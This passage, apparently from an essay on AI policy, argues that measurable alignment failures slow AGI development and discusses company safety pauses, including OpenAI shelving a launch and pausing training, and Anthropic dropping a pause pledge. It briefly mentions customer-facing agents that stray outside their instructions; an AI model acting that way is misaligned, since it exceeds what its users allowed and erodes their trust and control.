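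Alignment failures can also slow AGI down, which the arithmetic leaves out. Customers don't want an agent that strays outside its instructions, and OpenAI gave up a product launch because of this problem. In August 2026 the company also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it paused further work on its most capable ones. Measurable alignment problems slow work on AGI, the easier goal, as long as companies stop when a test fails.

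So far, AI companies have decided for themselves whether to pause development for safety. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer do so without a significant lead over competitors. The managers of a national program dedicated to beating China would find the same exception harder to avoid, because they would have to explain to Congress why they had stopped while a rival had not.
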